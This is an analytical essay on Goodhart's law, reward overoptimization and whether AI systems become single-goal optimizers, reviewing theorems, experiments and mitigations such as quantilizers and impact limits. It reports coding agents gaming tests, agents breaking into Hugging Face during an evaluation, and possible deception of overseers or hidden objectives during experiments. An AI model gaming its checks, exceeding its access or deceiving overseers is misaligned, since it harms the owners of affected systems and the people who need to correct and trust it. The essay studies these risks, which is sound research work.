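But the formula counts the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description. If one outcome in a trillion were safe, picking one would take only about 40 bits. It would take a terabyte only if the safe share were about one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. That is conceivable if nearly all possible histories are meaningless noise, but people could exclude the noise with a short rule, and the theorem assumes that no such rule is available.

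### Can a system learn about one outcome from another?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one is bad doesn't help predict the values of the others. But people often value similar outcomes similarly. Someone who hates a blackout in March will also hate one in April. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes belong to known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent.

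The same formula holds, except that a is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. For example, if a missing power station prevents the agent from keeping the lights on all winter, it also prevents the same outcome with one light bulb changed.

This is convincing for groups of near-copies. It is less so for a broad group, such as all histories in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt, because a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. If its chance of success were close to 1, the minimum would fall from millions of bits to two or three. How much people must specify therefore depends largely on how broadly a system can generalize from what they tell it, and whether it generalizes as they would.

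The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. But people mostly want things similar to what they have already experienced, and these are often attainable.

Marklund and colleagues believe their results apply to any objective the AI industry now produces. But they add that developers usually stop training early and then release a system whose internal numbers no longer change. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective, and they leave open whether it might behave as if it were. Their theorem concerns an agent that already satisfies premise 2, so it can't show that a language model would become such an agent.

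### When a poor objective can still help

A poor objective can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*. They consider an agent that starts with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world or what the designers want. Optimization pressure determines how far the agent moves from this random choice to get a higher score.

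They prove that however little information the designers provide, some objective containing no more than that amount can improve on the starting point at some level of pressure, as long as some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others. For the proof, they construct an objective from a weak signal about what people want and a lot of random noise. Under light pressure, the noise is as likely to favor bad policies as good ones, so it cancels out on average, while the signal always favors good ones. Under heavy pressure, the agent seeks the highest scores, which may be mostly noise.

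An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the rise and fall. An AI can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Chance at the start | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average true value starts at 0.743. With a Boltzmann optimizer, it rises to about 0.86 at power 28, where the system gives the good answer 92 percent of the time. It falls back below 0.743 after about power 121 and ends at 0.4. The value rises first because the good answer's score is well above the mediocre one's but only slightly below the bad one's. Moderate pressure removes the mediocre answer, but it takes much more to make the rare bad answer common.

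Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable objective exists, but the designers may not have chosen one. At the junction with four equally likely settings, any amount of optimization makes things worse. If the crash had only 1 percent of the starting probability and the other settings split the rest equally, expected human value would rise from 0.66 to about 0.82 at an optimization power of 9, then fall below 0.66 after a power of about 25. The theorem also doesn't specify how much optimization pressure to use or how large the gain will be, and the gain might be tiny.

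### Finding the point where optimization starts to hurt

Other papers try to locate the turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that use a proxy score to choose among a language model's answers. Under the paper's conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases. Suppose the AI in the last example drafts several answers at random and sends the one with the highest proxy score. The average true value of the answer it sends is highest, at 0.844, when it writes four drafts. With 19 or more drafts, the average is lower than if it had written only one.

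A turning point doesn't always exist. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a model simple enough to solve mathematically and finds that a best number of drafts exists only if the judge's standards are wrong enough.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. If a proxy score is the true value plus an error, an extremely high score can come from an extremely good outcome or an extremely large error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful if extreme true values are common enough relative to extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

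In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this idea to training that penalizes a language model for moving too far from its original behavior. If extreme errors in the reward are rare enough, developers can relax the penalty and gain as much true utility as they like. If extreme errors are more common, some models can earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original. The researchers found that extreme errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they tested, but warn that future sources of reward may be worse.

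Errors may also be related to the true value. For example, a judge who can't check a proof might make the largest errors about wrong proofs that look elegant. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops earlier work's assumption that errors are unrelated to the true value, and considers cases in which extreme true values are rare. If extreme errors are rare too, optimization still helps. If extreme errors are more common, optimization can become harmful in cases where it would only have become useless had the errors been unrelated to the true value.

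Designers who know roughly how wrong their proxy is may be able to stop optimizing it in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the difference between the proxy and the true reward as an angle. If designers know that the angle is below some limit, they can calculate a stopping point before the true reward starts to fall. They may stop too soon, though, because the method stops before any reward within that angle of the proxy would fall. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead checks a sample of answers to see whether those with the highest scores are really the best, and uses this to decide when selection has gone too far. Both methods need information about the true reward, which would be hard to get for actions that people don't understand.

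### What happens in the limit may not happen in practice

The catastrophes that Cross and colleagues describe become certain only as power grows without limit. But in the Boltzmann model, a bad outcome's rarity gives little protection even at finite power. Suppose one bad state starts with a probability of one in a billion and scores 0.1 more than every other state. It becomes at least as likely as all the others combined at a power of about 207. Making the state a billion times rarer only doubles the power required, to about 414. Nobody knows how to measure a real system's power on this scale, or whether any machine could reach 207.

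In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) discuss the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* and take no position on whether it is true. It is weak in their sense because even someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could accept it, since no system may ever be able to optimize that strongly.

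It is easy to confuse two claims about the law. One is that every wrong goal becomes deadly at some level of power, which may differ from goal to goal. The other is that there is a single level of power beyond which almost every wrong goal is deadly. Only the second would let us call a system too dangerous without knowing much about its goal, and it would be of little use unless we knew that level.

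With a quantitative version of the law, we could work out when more optimization starts to do harm, when the result becomes worse than no optimization, and when people die. The distances between these points matter as much as the points. In the example with three answers, quality begins to fall at power 28 but stays above its starting level until 121, so someone watching might have time to stop. If a system's power grew very quickly, or the decline were much steeper, there might be no useful warning.

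Kovarik and colleagues doubt that simple models can test the usual argument for extinction. They compare it to the argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument, however accurate it is otherwise. To test the extinction argument, a model must treat people and happiness as complicated arrangements of simpler things rather than as ready-made labels. It must also let the agent take almost anything apart, include outcomes that amount to extinction, and give the agent some way around the limits people put on it. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle might erase the chalk or build a second robot outside the circle.

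The railway junction example fails this test. Its crash is just a label with a number attached, and the agent can only set two switches. The example shows how a small error can become more important, but it is not evidence of whether a real system would kill everyone.

A model with all the necessary features might be too complicated to solve. Researchers could instead experiment with increasingly powerful AI, but that could cause the disaster they want to study. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. They are more hopeful about dividing the question into smaller parts and studying each with a manageable model.

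## What experiments on current AI systems show

Researchers can already test some of these smaller questions on language models. To test premise 2, they have to find out whether a trained system behaves like an optimizer and whether it pursues one objective or many.

### What happens when a learned proxy is pushed too hard

To train a language model on people's preferences, developers often build a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on it, so the reward model serves as a proxy for what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as they are optimized harder against such a proxy.

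Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) took their place. Its verdict, the "gold" score, counted as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train and check smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the answers of a model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by having the model write n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score was still rising. For the best of n answers, this formula fitted the results:

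gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behavior, and α and β depend on the proxy. Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the model writes about 1,400 answers, then declines slowly to 1.16 at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

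Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. A larger language model did not make the problem worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same d for a model of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that a proxy becomes more dangerous just because a more capable model is trained on it, although both models were far weaker than today's.

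*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much more data would help. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest gold score that optimization could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion (M⁴) to double it. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, which would make additional data somewhat more useful.

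These experiments confirm, for learned proxies, the rise and fall that the mathematical models predict. But both gold-score studies used another AI model in place of people, and the researchers supplied the optimization from outside the language model. For example, when a short program picks the best of 60,000 answers, the program does the optimizing. The results therefore don't show whether the language model has an objective of its own.

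### Do models drift toward a single goal?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, let the models make the decisions. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks described in text, and ran each model ten times on each task for 100 steps. At every step the model chose how much to consume or harvest, then saw the new totals and its reward. The tasks were:

- harvesting a resource without preventing it from growing back
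- keeping one quantity near a target while random events disturbed it
- keeping two such quantities near their targets
- dividing a limited harvest between two goods, each worth less the more the model already had

Both models could generally keep one quantity near its target. When they had to manage two, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. By step 99 it was consuming 325, and the quantity was almost 11,000 units too high. In one harvesting trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing ten units fairly evenly between two goods. From step 11 it settled on taking all ten from the first good, and finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the goods helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

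Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models seem to balance several limited goals, but that their underlying mechanisms are still biased toward maximizing one goal without limit. The first example doesn't fit this conclusion well. The reward fell as a quantity moved away from its target, so a system trying to maximize its reward would have stopped consuming. Continuing to consume lowered the model's reward, whereas a paperclip maximizer would increase the number of paperclips. GPT-4o mini also still had the first quantity within 3 units of its target at the end, so it hadn't sacrificed one goal for the other.

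Its consumption rose by exactly five units at most steps, which suggests that it was continuing a number pattern. The researchers consider this explanation too, and call it "self-imitation drift". The model predicts its next action from its recent actions and disregards its instructions. They also suggest that training may add up different rewards in a way that makes concentrating on one good enough. The harvesting example fits this second explanation better, because the model kept collecting something of value, though less than it could have.

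Some trials succeeded to the end, and the study can't show how common the failures are. It covers two small models that are now old, and it reports selected excerpts without total scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging the trials would hide the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and favor different goals. That is a good reason not to average them, but a count of failed trials would have avoided the problem.

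*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models departed from their instructions over long conversations, including some in which a model played a user with a goal. The departure leveled off, and reminding the model of its goal reduced it. The study looked at a different kind of error, but it suggests that runaway behavior is not the usual result of a long conversation.

### Do preferences become more coherent as models grow?

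Researchers have also looked for objectives by asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, with each pair in both orders, and made the models choose one outcome each time.

The researchers then looked for cycles in the models' preferences, like the one that keeps the traveler driving between Memphis, Chicago and New York. If a model decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent did. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models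 named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also preferred outcomes in which their own values had not changed. This is relevant to premise 5, although the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models generally had stronger preferences against gaining power by force.

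Even if we accept all these results, they don't show that models have a single value, because the fitted utility functions covered outcomes of very different kinds. To compare quantities, the researchers fitted curves of this form, where N is the number of units of some good:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility, so going from 100 to 200 lives adds as much as going from 1 to 2. A system dividing 100 units between two goods with identical utility curves of this kind would do best by giving 50 to each. A paperclip maximizer values every additional paperclip equally and would never divide its resources this way.

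It is also unclear whether the preferences affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent rankings. A utility function predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to fit it. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

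| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, instead of low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" as a description of the model | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better. An optimizer would have worked harder for the outcomes it valued. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, but the promise of a harmful outcome made their work worse, so they were not ignoring the consequences entirely. The experiment covers only the quality of written work, and preferences could still matter when a model chooses between actions.

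Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models pick between tasks and then start on the one they picked. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The preferences were varied and rather ordinary. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks such as alphabetizing, liked explaining concepts, disliked giving product recommendations, and avoided questions whose honest answers would upset the person asking. Nearly all of them most liked questions that led to the kind of text they write when they can write about anything. The researchers argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, which supports the concern that systems acquire aims nobody chose. But a system with many mild preferences about its work isn't close to having a single goal.

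Other tests have given mixed results on how consistent models are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent on standard economic tests. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test that changes the options slightly. Suppose a model prefers funding a school to funding a clinic, and prefers funding a better school to funding the original one. It should then prefer the better school to the clinic, but models often fail comparisons of this kind. GPT-5.4-Mini was coherent 74.3 percent of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6 percent, even when both could reason before answering. Reasoning affected the results more than model size did.

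These findings are compatible if models have learned fairly stable rankings of familiar options but don't derive them from a general standard. A utility function could then fit a fixed list of choices well but fail when the options change. Models' numerical estimates can also be inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates didn't fit any single utility function. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, the results show a weakness in calculating with values and tell us less about what the models themselves prefer.

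### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a mess?

If a system fails because it has the wrong goal, it should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study models' mistakes. They generally gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a robot should stop at a line but stops 1 meter past it half the time and 5 meters past it the other half. On average it stops 3 meters past the line, so bias² is 9, variance is 4 and error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31 percent. A second robot stops on the line half the time and 2 meters past it the other half,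 so its bias² and variance are both 1. Its error-incoherence is higher, at 50 percent, even though it is more accurate and more consistent than the first robot.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same problem. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their mistakes on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error from variance stayed the same or rose with size, and that trend was noisy.

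In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimizer stepping toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

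Most of these tasks had a correct answer, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. A wrong answer to a chemistry question doesn't serve any rival goal, so the experiments had little chance of finding one. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models became more capable and their other errors disappeared. Gao and colleagues' curves show that kind of bias, since harder optimization moved the answers toward whatever the proxy overvalued.

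*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) measures something like the consistency of a model's preferences, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues) measures how scattered its mistakes are. Their results appear to conflict on whether stronger models are more coherent, but both can be right, just as an accountant can have perfectly consistent preferences and still make scattered mistakes in a long calculation.

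BioBlue reports that the models' failures were not random, while Hägele and colleagues found that long tasks make failures less consistent. Both findings can be true of the same behavior. For example, a model might be asked to divide ten units equally between two goods, but give everything to the first good in half of its trials and everything to the second in the other half. Each good gets the correct average of five units, so the bias is zero and the error-incoherence is 100 percent, even though the model pursues only one good in every trial. A high error-incoherence therefore rules out one fixed goal that lasts across trials, but not a goal that the model settles on by chance and then pursues.

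### Reward hacking in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, have many opportunities for reward hacking because other programs often check their work automatically. An agent that has to make a sorting program pass five tests could store the five expected answers instead of writing code that sorts. Marklund and colleagues note that most reward hacking described in earlier research was harmless.

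An optimizer that cared only about passing tests would cheat whenever cheating was the most reliable way to pass. At least one model seems to have cheated in a less calculating way. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to emotions. When the model repeatedly failed software tests, a pattern corresponding to desperation helped cause it to devise a way to cheat.

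The timing alone would prove little, because an agent that only wanted to pass could also start cheating after several failures. It might at first give honest work a 90 percent chance of passing and cheating an 80 percent chance, then cheat once the failures had lowered its estimate for honest work to 30 percent. The causal role of the desperation pattern is better evidence, because it suggests that the decision depends on more than a comparison of expected scores. The cheating is still unsafe, but it looks more like what a stressed employee might do than what a paperclip maximizer would do.

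In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

This motive fits an agent pursuing a task at least as well as one pursuing a single lasting value. Anyone who wants to do well on a test has a reason to find out how the examiners mark it, whether they care about marks for their own sake or just want to finish the job. The incident therefore doesn't rule out a permanent desire for high scores. To establish one, we would need to see the agents seek high scores in other settings, especially where doing so interfered with their work.

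*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also argues that a language model's goals come from its users' prompts. The incident is compatible with this argument but makes it less reassuring, because a temporary goal was enough to lead the agents to break into someone else's system. An objective that lasts for a single afternoon can therefore satisfy premise 4, although it gives an agent no reason to keep taking resources after the task is over.

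### How to recognize a one-value optimizer

Several measurements would distinguish a one-value optimizer from a system with many weak aims better than the existing studies do:

| Test | One-value optimizer | System with many weak aims |
|---|---|---|
| Offer slightly more of what it seems to want, at a rising cost to everything else | Accepts at any cost | Refuses once the cost is high enough |
| Give it a large amount of what it seems to want | Keeps seeking more | Turns to something else |
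| Block its usual method | Finds another way to the same result | Often settles for a different result |
| Repeat the task many times | Methods may vary, but the result stays much the same | Results vary too |
| Move it to an unrelated task | Pursues the same objective there | Takes on new aims |

The first test resembles the pain-score doctor's choice to lie for a tiny gain. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates of this kind, but from choices between imaginary outcomes. A stronger experiment would let an agent do real work and give up something its past choices show it prefers, such as an interesting task, for a slightly higher score. If the agent accepted every such trade the researchers tried, however much it had to give up, this would be much better evidence of a single value than consistent answers about imaginary outcomes.

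Blocking an agent's method and repeating its task would reveal persistence, but a chess program passes both tests and still stops pursuing a win when the game ends. Giving the agent an unrelated task is therefore the most important test. Researchers could tell an agent that it had finished an evaluation, give it a different job, and leave information about the old scoring system where it could get it only by doing the new job less well. An agent whose only objective was to complete the evaluation would ignore the information. One that kept looking for it, job after job, would have an objective that its instructions didn't supply.

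The results could be misleading if a model recognized the experiment and hid its objective. Researchers would have to include situations where the model had no apparent reason to think anyone was watching, and check its internal activity as well as its choices. They could also test copies of one model given different amounts of reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right that search gradually replaces imitation as the source of a system's behavior, the copies with more of this training should accept worse trades and pursue the same objective in more kinds of work.

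## Giving the system more objectives, or less optimization

Someone can accept that a powerful one-value optimizer would be a disaster and conclude only that designers should build a different kind of system. Designers could give the system several objectives, limit how hard it optimizes, keep correcting its objective, or leave it uncertain about what people want. Each proposal is meant to make at least one of the five premises false.

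### Several objectives

In 2021 David Silver and three colleagues argued in "Reward is enough" that maximizing a reward, defined as a single number, could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They imagined an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, quarry new ones, and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation.

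Silver and colleagues meant this as an attractive prospect. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that it is strikingly similar to the paperclip maximizer. They would give a system a separate score for each thing people care about, which would make premise 3 less true. They point out that animals also have many separate drives, even though evolution selects only for reproduction. An animal has to respond to pain immediately, but it can put off responding to hunger for hours or days.

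Silver and colleagues had already observed that a single reward can be a weighted sum of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a factory has three possible plans:

| Plan | Output | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| All output | 100 | 0 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 |
| All safety | 0 | 100 |

Suppose one plan scores 100 on output and 0 on safety, a second scores 45 on both, and a third scores 0 on output and 100 on safety. If output has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, their weighted totals are 100w, 45 and 100(1 − w). One of the two extreme plans always totals at least 50, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan. Requiring a score of at least 40 on each objective rules out both extremes and leaves only the balanced plan.

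This is an argument against adding objectives together more than against using one number. A system that scored each plan by the lower of its two results would also choose the balanced plan. But if output and safety can each take any value, no single score can represent the rule that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in output.

Thresholds also protect people from badly chosen weights. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, an objective that gave beauty a twentieth of its proper weight left people with no beauty and a total of 4.25. If beauty could not fall below 2, the same objective would leave them with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a total of 6.

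Designers must choose carefully what the threshold applies to. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) explains that many methods for training safe agents limit the expected sum of some cost over time, which lets good moments compensate for bad ones. Suppose a boiler must stay below 100 degrees, but the rule limits only its average temperature over ten hours. Nine hours at 60 degrees and one at 400 average 94 degrees, so the boiler can explode without breaking the rule.

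The main objection is that a longer list of objectives still omits things. An optimizer that keeps output and safety above 40 may still sacrifice the workers' privacy or the river behind the factory. Neth notes that machine learning researchers sometimes require a system to do well on a set of proxies, but the set can still miss whatever nobody knows how to measure.

Vamplew and colleagues don't expect designers to get the list of objectives right the first time. They propose a cycle in which the system works out the best policy for each of many possible sets of priorities, then follows the one that fits its current priorities. An overseer reviews the results and can change the priorities, order more training or add a missing objective. Scoring each objective separately helps the overseer see which trade-off led to a bad decision. But this remedy works only if premise 5 is false. Vamplew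 and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligence might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

A system may also fail to balance the objectives it has. In the 2025 BioBlue experiments, language models told to keep two quantities near their targets often pushed one far beyond its target.

### Limited optimization

If every objective omits something, designers could instead make the system optimize less strongly for its objective, which would make premise 2 false. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a person and an expected utility maximizer.

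A quantilizer starts with the actions people would ordinarily take and the probability of each. It ranks them by expected utility, then picks at random from the best fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer that always takes the highest-ranked action that a person might take.

The advantage of this design is that it limits harm even if nobody can say in advance what the harm would be. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property on which this depends. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then:

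Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If we multiply both sides by the harm each action does and add up over all actions, we find that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level.

Suppose a company wants an AI to make money on the stock market. People would ordinarily choose among 10,000 plans with equal probability, and the plan that makes the most money does so by crashing the market. If we count a crash as a harm of 1, the ordinary expected harm is 0.0001. A maximizer always chooses the crash. A quantilizer with a q of 1 percent picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it causes a crash only one time in a hundred. Its expected harm is 0.01, which is exactly the limit of 100 times the ordinary expected harm.

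MIRI adds that a quantilizer may avoid a problem with systems that only look for a good enough result. Such a system might build a maximizer to do its work, since a maximizer's results would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer would be unlikely to build one if people rarely would.

### When the limit on harm is too weak

The limit is reassuring only if ordinary actions are very safe. If 1 percent of a laboratory's ordinary plans would start a pandemic, a quantilizer with a q of 1 percent might start one every time and still stay within the limit.

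The limit also weakens as people ask for more impressive results. To find a plan that people would think of only once in a million attempts, q has to be about one in a million. If the worst possible harm is 1 and the ordinary expected harm is only 0.0001, the limit is then 100, which rules out nothing.

MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if the stock market system makes 100 separate decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is 63 percent. Long plans have a similar problem. If the system picks each of five steps separately from the best 1 percent, it can become 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely as a person to carry out a particular plan.

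Competition makes a small q attractive. Suppose the profits from ordinary plans follow a normal distribution. A company that uses a q of 1 percent can expect a profit about 2.7 standard deviations above average. Reducing q to 0.01 percent raises this to about 4.0, but it also raises the limit on harm in the stock market example from 0.01 to 1. The company keeps the extra profit but shares the risk of a crash with everyone else. Marklund and colleagues proved that some poor objectives become useful under moderate optimization pressure, but they also warn that limiting an AI's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

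### Tests of limited optimization

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the ordinary actions. In one, a car had to drive out of a valley quickly, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

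In all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high proxy score but did badly at the real task. The hopping robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers, but only the hopping robot with a q of 1 percent did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This was surprising for pinball, the only task the mathematical guarantee covered. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate an action, and Carey suggests that errors in learning from a limited number of demonstrations may also weaken it.

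Developers of language models already limit optimization by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behavior. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) instead penalizes only answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the language model can still improve elsewhere. In its experiments, this avoided over-optimization better than the other methods tested. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tunes how strongly a system selects among a model's draft answers. This produced significantly better results than always choosing the draft with the highest proxy score, and needed little extra computation.

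These results may not carry over to much more capable systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that must stay close to a model's predictions of what a trusted person would do. It proves that this restriction becomes unreliable for advanced agents if the model predicts by weighing many possible explanations of the person's behavior.

The difficulty arises partly because a careful predictor can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen. Suppose a trusted engineer would never disable an alarm, but the model has no examples of her in a similar emergency and assigns this action a probability of one in a thousand. Disabling the alarm then uses only about 10 bits of the agent's allowed distance from the model, because log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. If the reward is large enough, the agent will do it. The same error would weaken a quantilizer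 that had to learn from data what people ordinarily do.

Today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem could plausibly arise in practice. They propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Correction over time

People could also keep correcting the objective, as in Neth's chill optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting people replace the proxy objective or switch the system off at regular intervals.

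Their first result is that if people know only that the system will raise its proxy score, it might destroy much of something they value in return for almost nothing. The only way to guarantee that they lose nothing is to switch it off immediately.

They therefore also assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. It may still reduce the diversity of a website's content, but only to increase something included in its proxy. People can then choose a proxy that is safe for a short time by working out which attributes would add the most to true utility per unit of resources and including those.

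In the website example, revenue and engagement quality start much lower than diversity and well-being, so a small increase in either takes only about a third as many resources as the same increase in diversity or well-being. The proxy should therefore contain revenue and engagement quality. If the system raises them together, the best time to stop it is when all four attributes are at 5. If people don't check until revenue and engagement quality have reached 6, the total of the four attributes will have fallen from 20 to about 19.5, and it will keep falling until they intervene.

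Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method works if the system changes the world slowly enough compared with how often people check. But it can stop working before the world is as good as possible. Suppose the first three attributes are at 4 and well-being is at 7.21. Raising any of the first three would be equally valuable. A proxy that can contain only two attributes must omit one of them, and the system might lower that one to raise the other two.

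The solution is to combine correction with an *impact limit*, a rule that the system may not change anything outside its proxy. This rule makes premise 4 false, because the system can no longer take resources from the things its objective omits. At each step, people choose the attribute that most needs resources and the one that least needs them, and let the system trade one for the other:

| What the system trades | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
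|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 7.21 | 19.21 |
| Well-being for revenue | 5.83 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Revenue for engagement | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Well-being for diversity | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |

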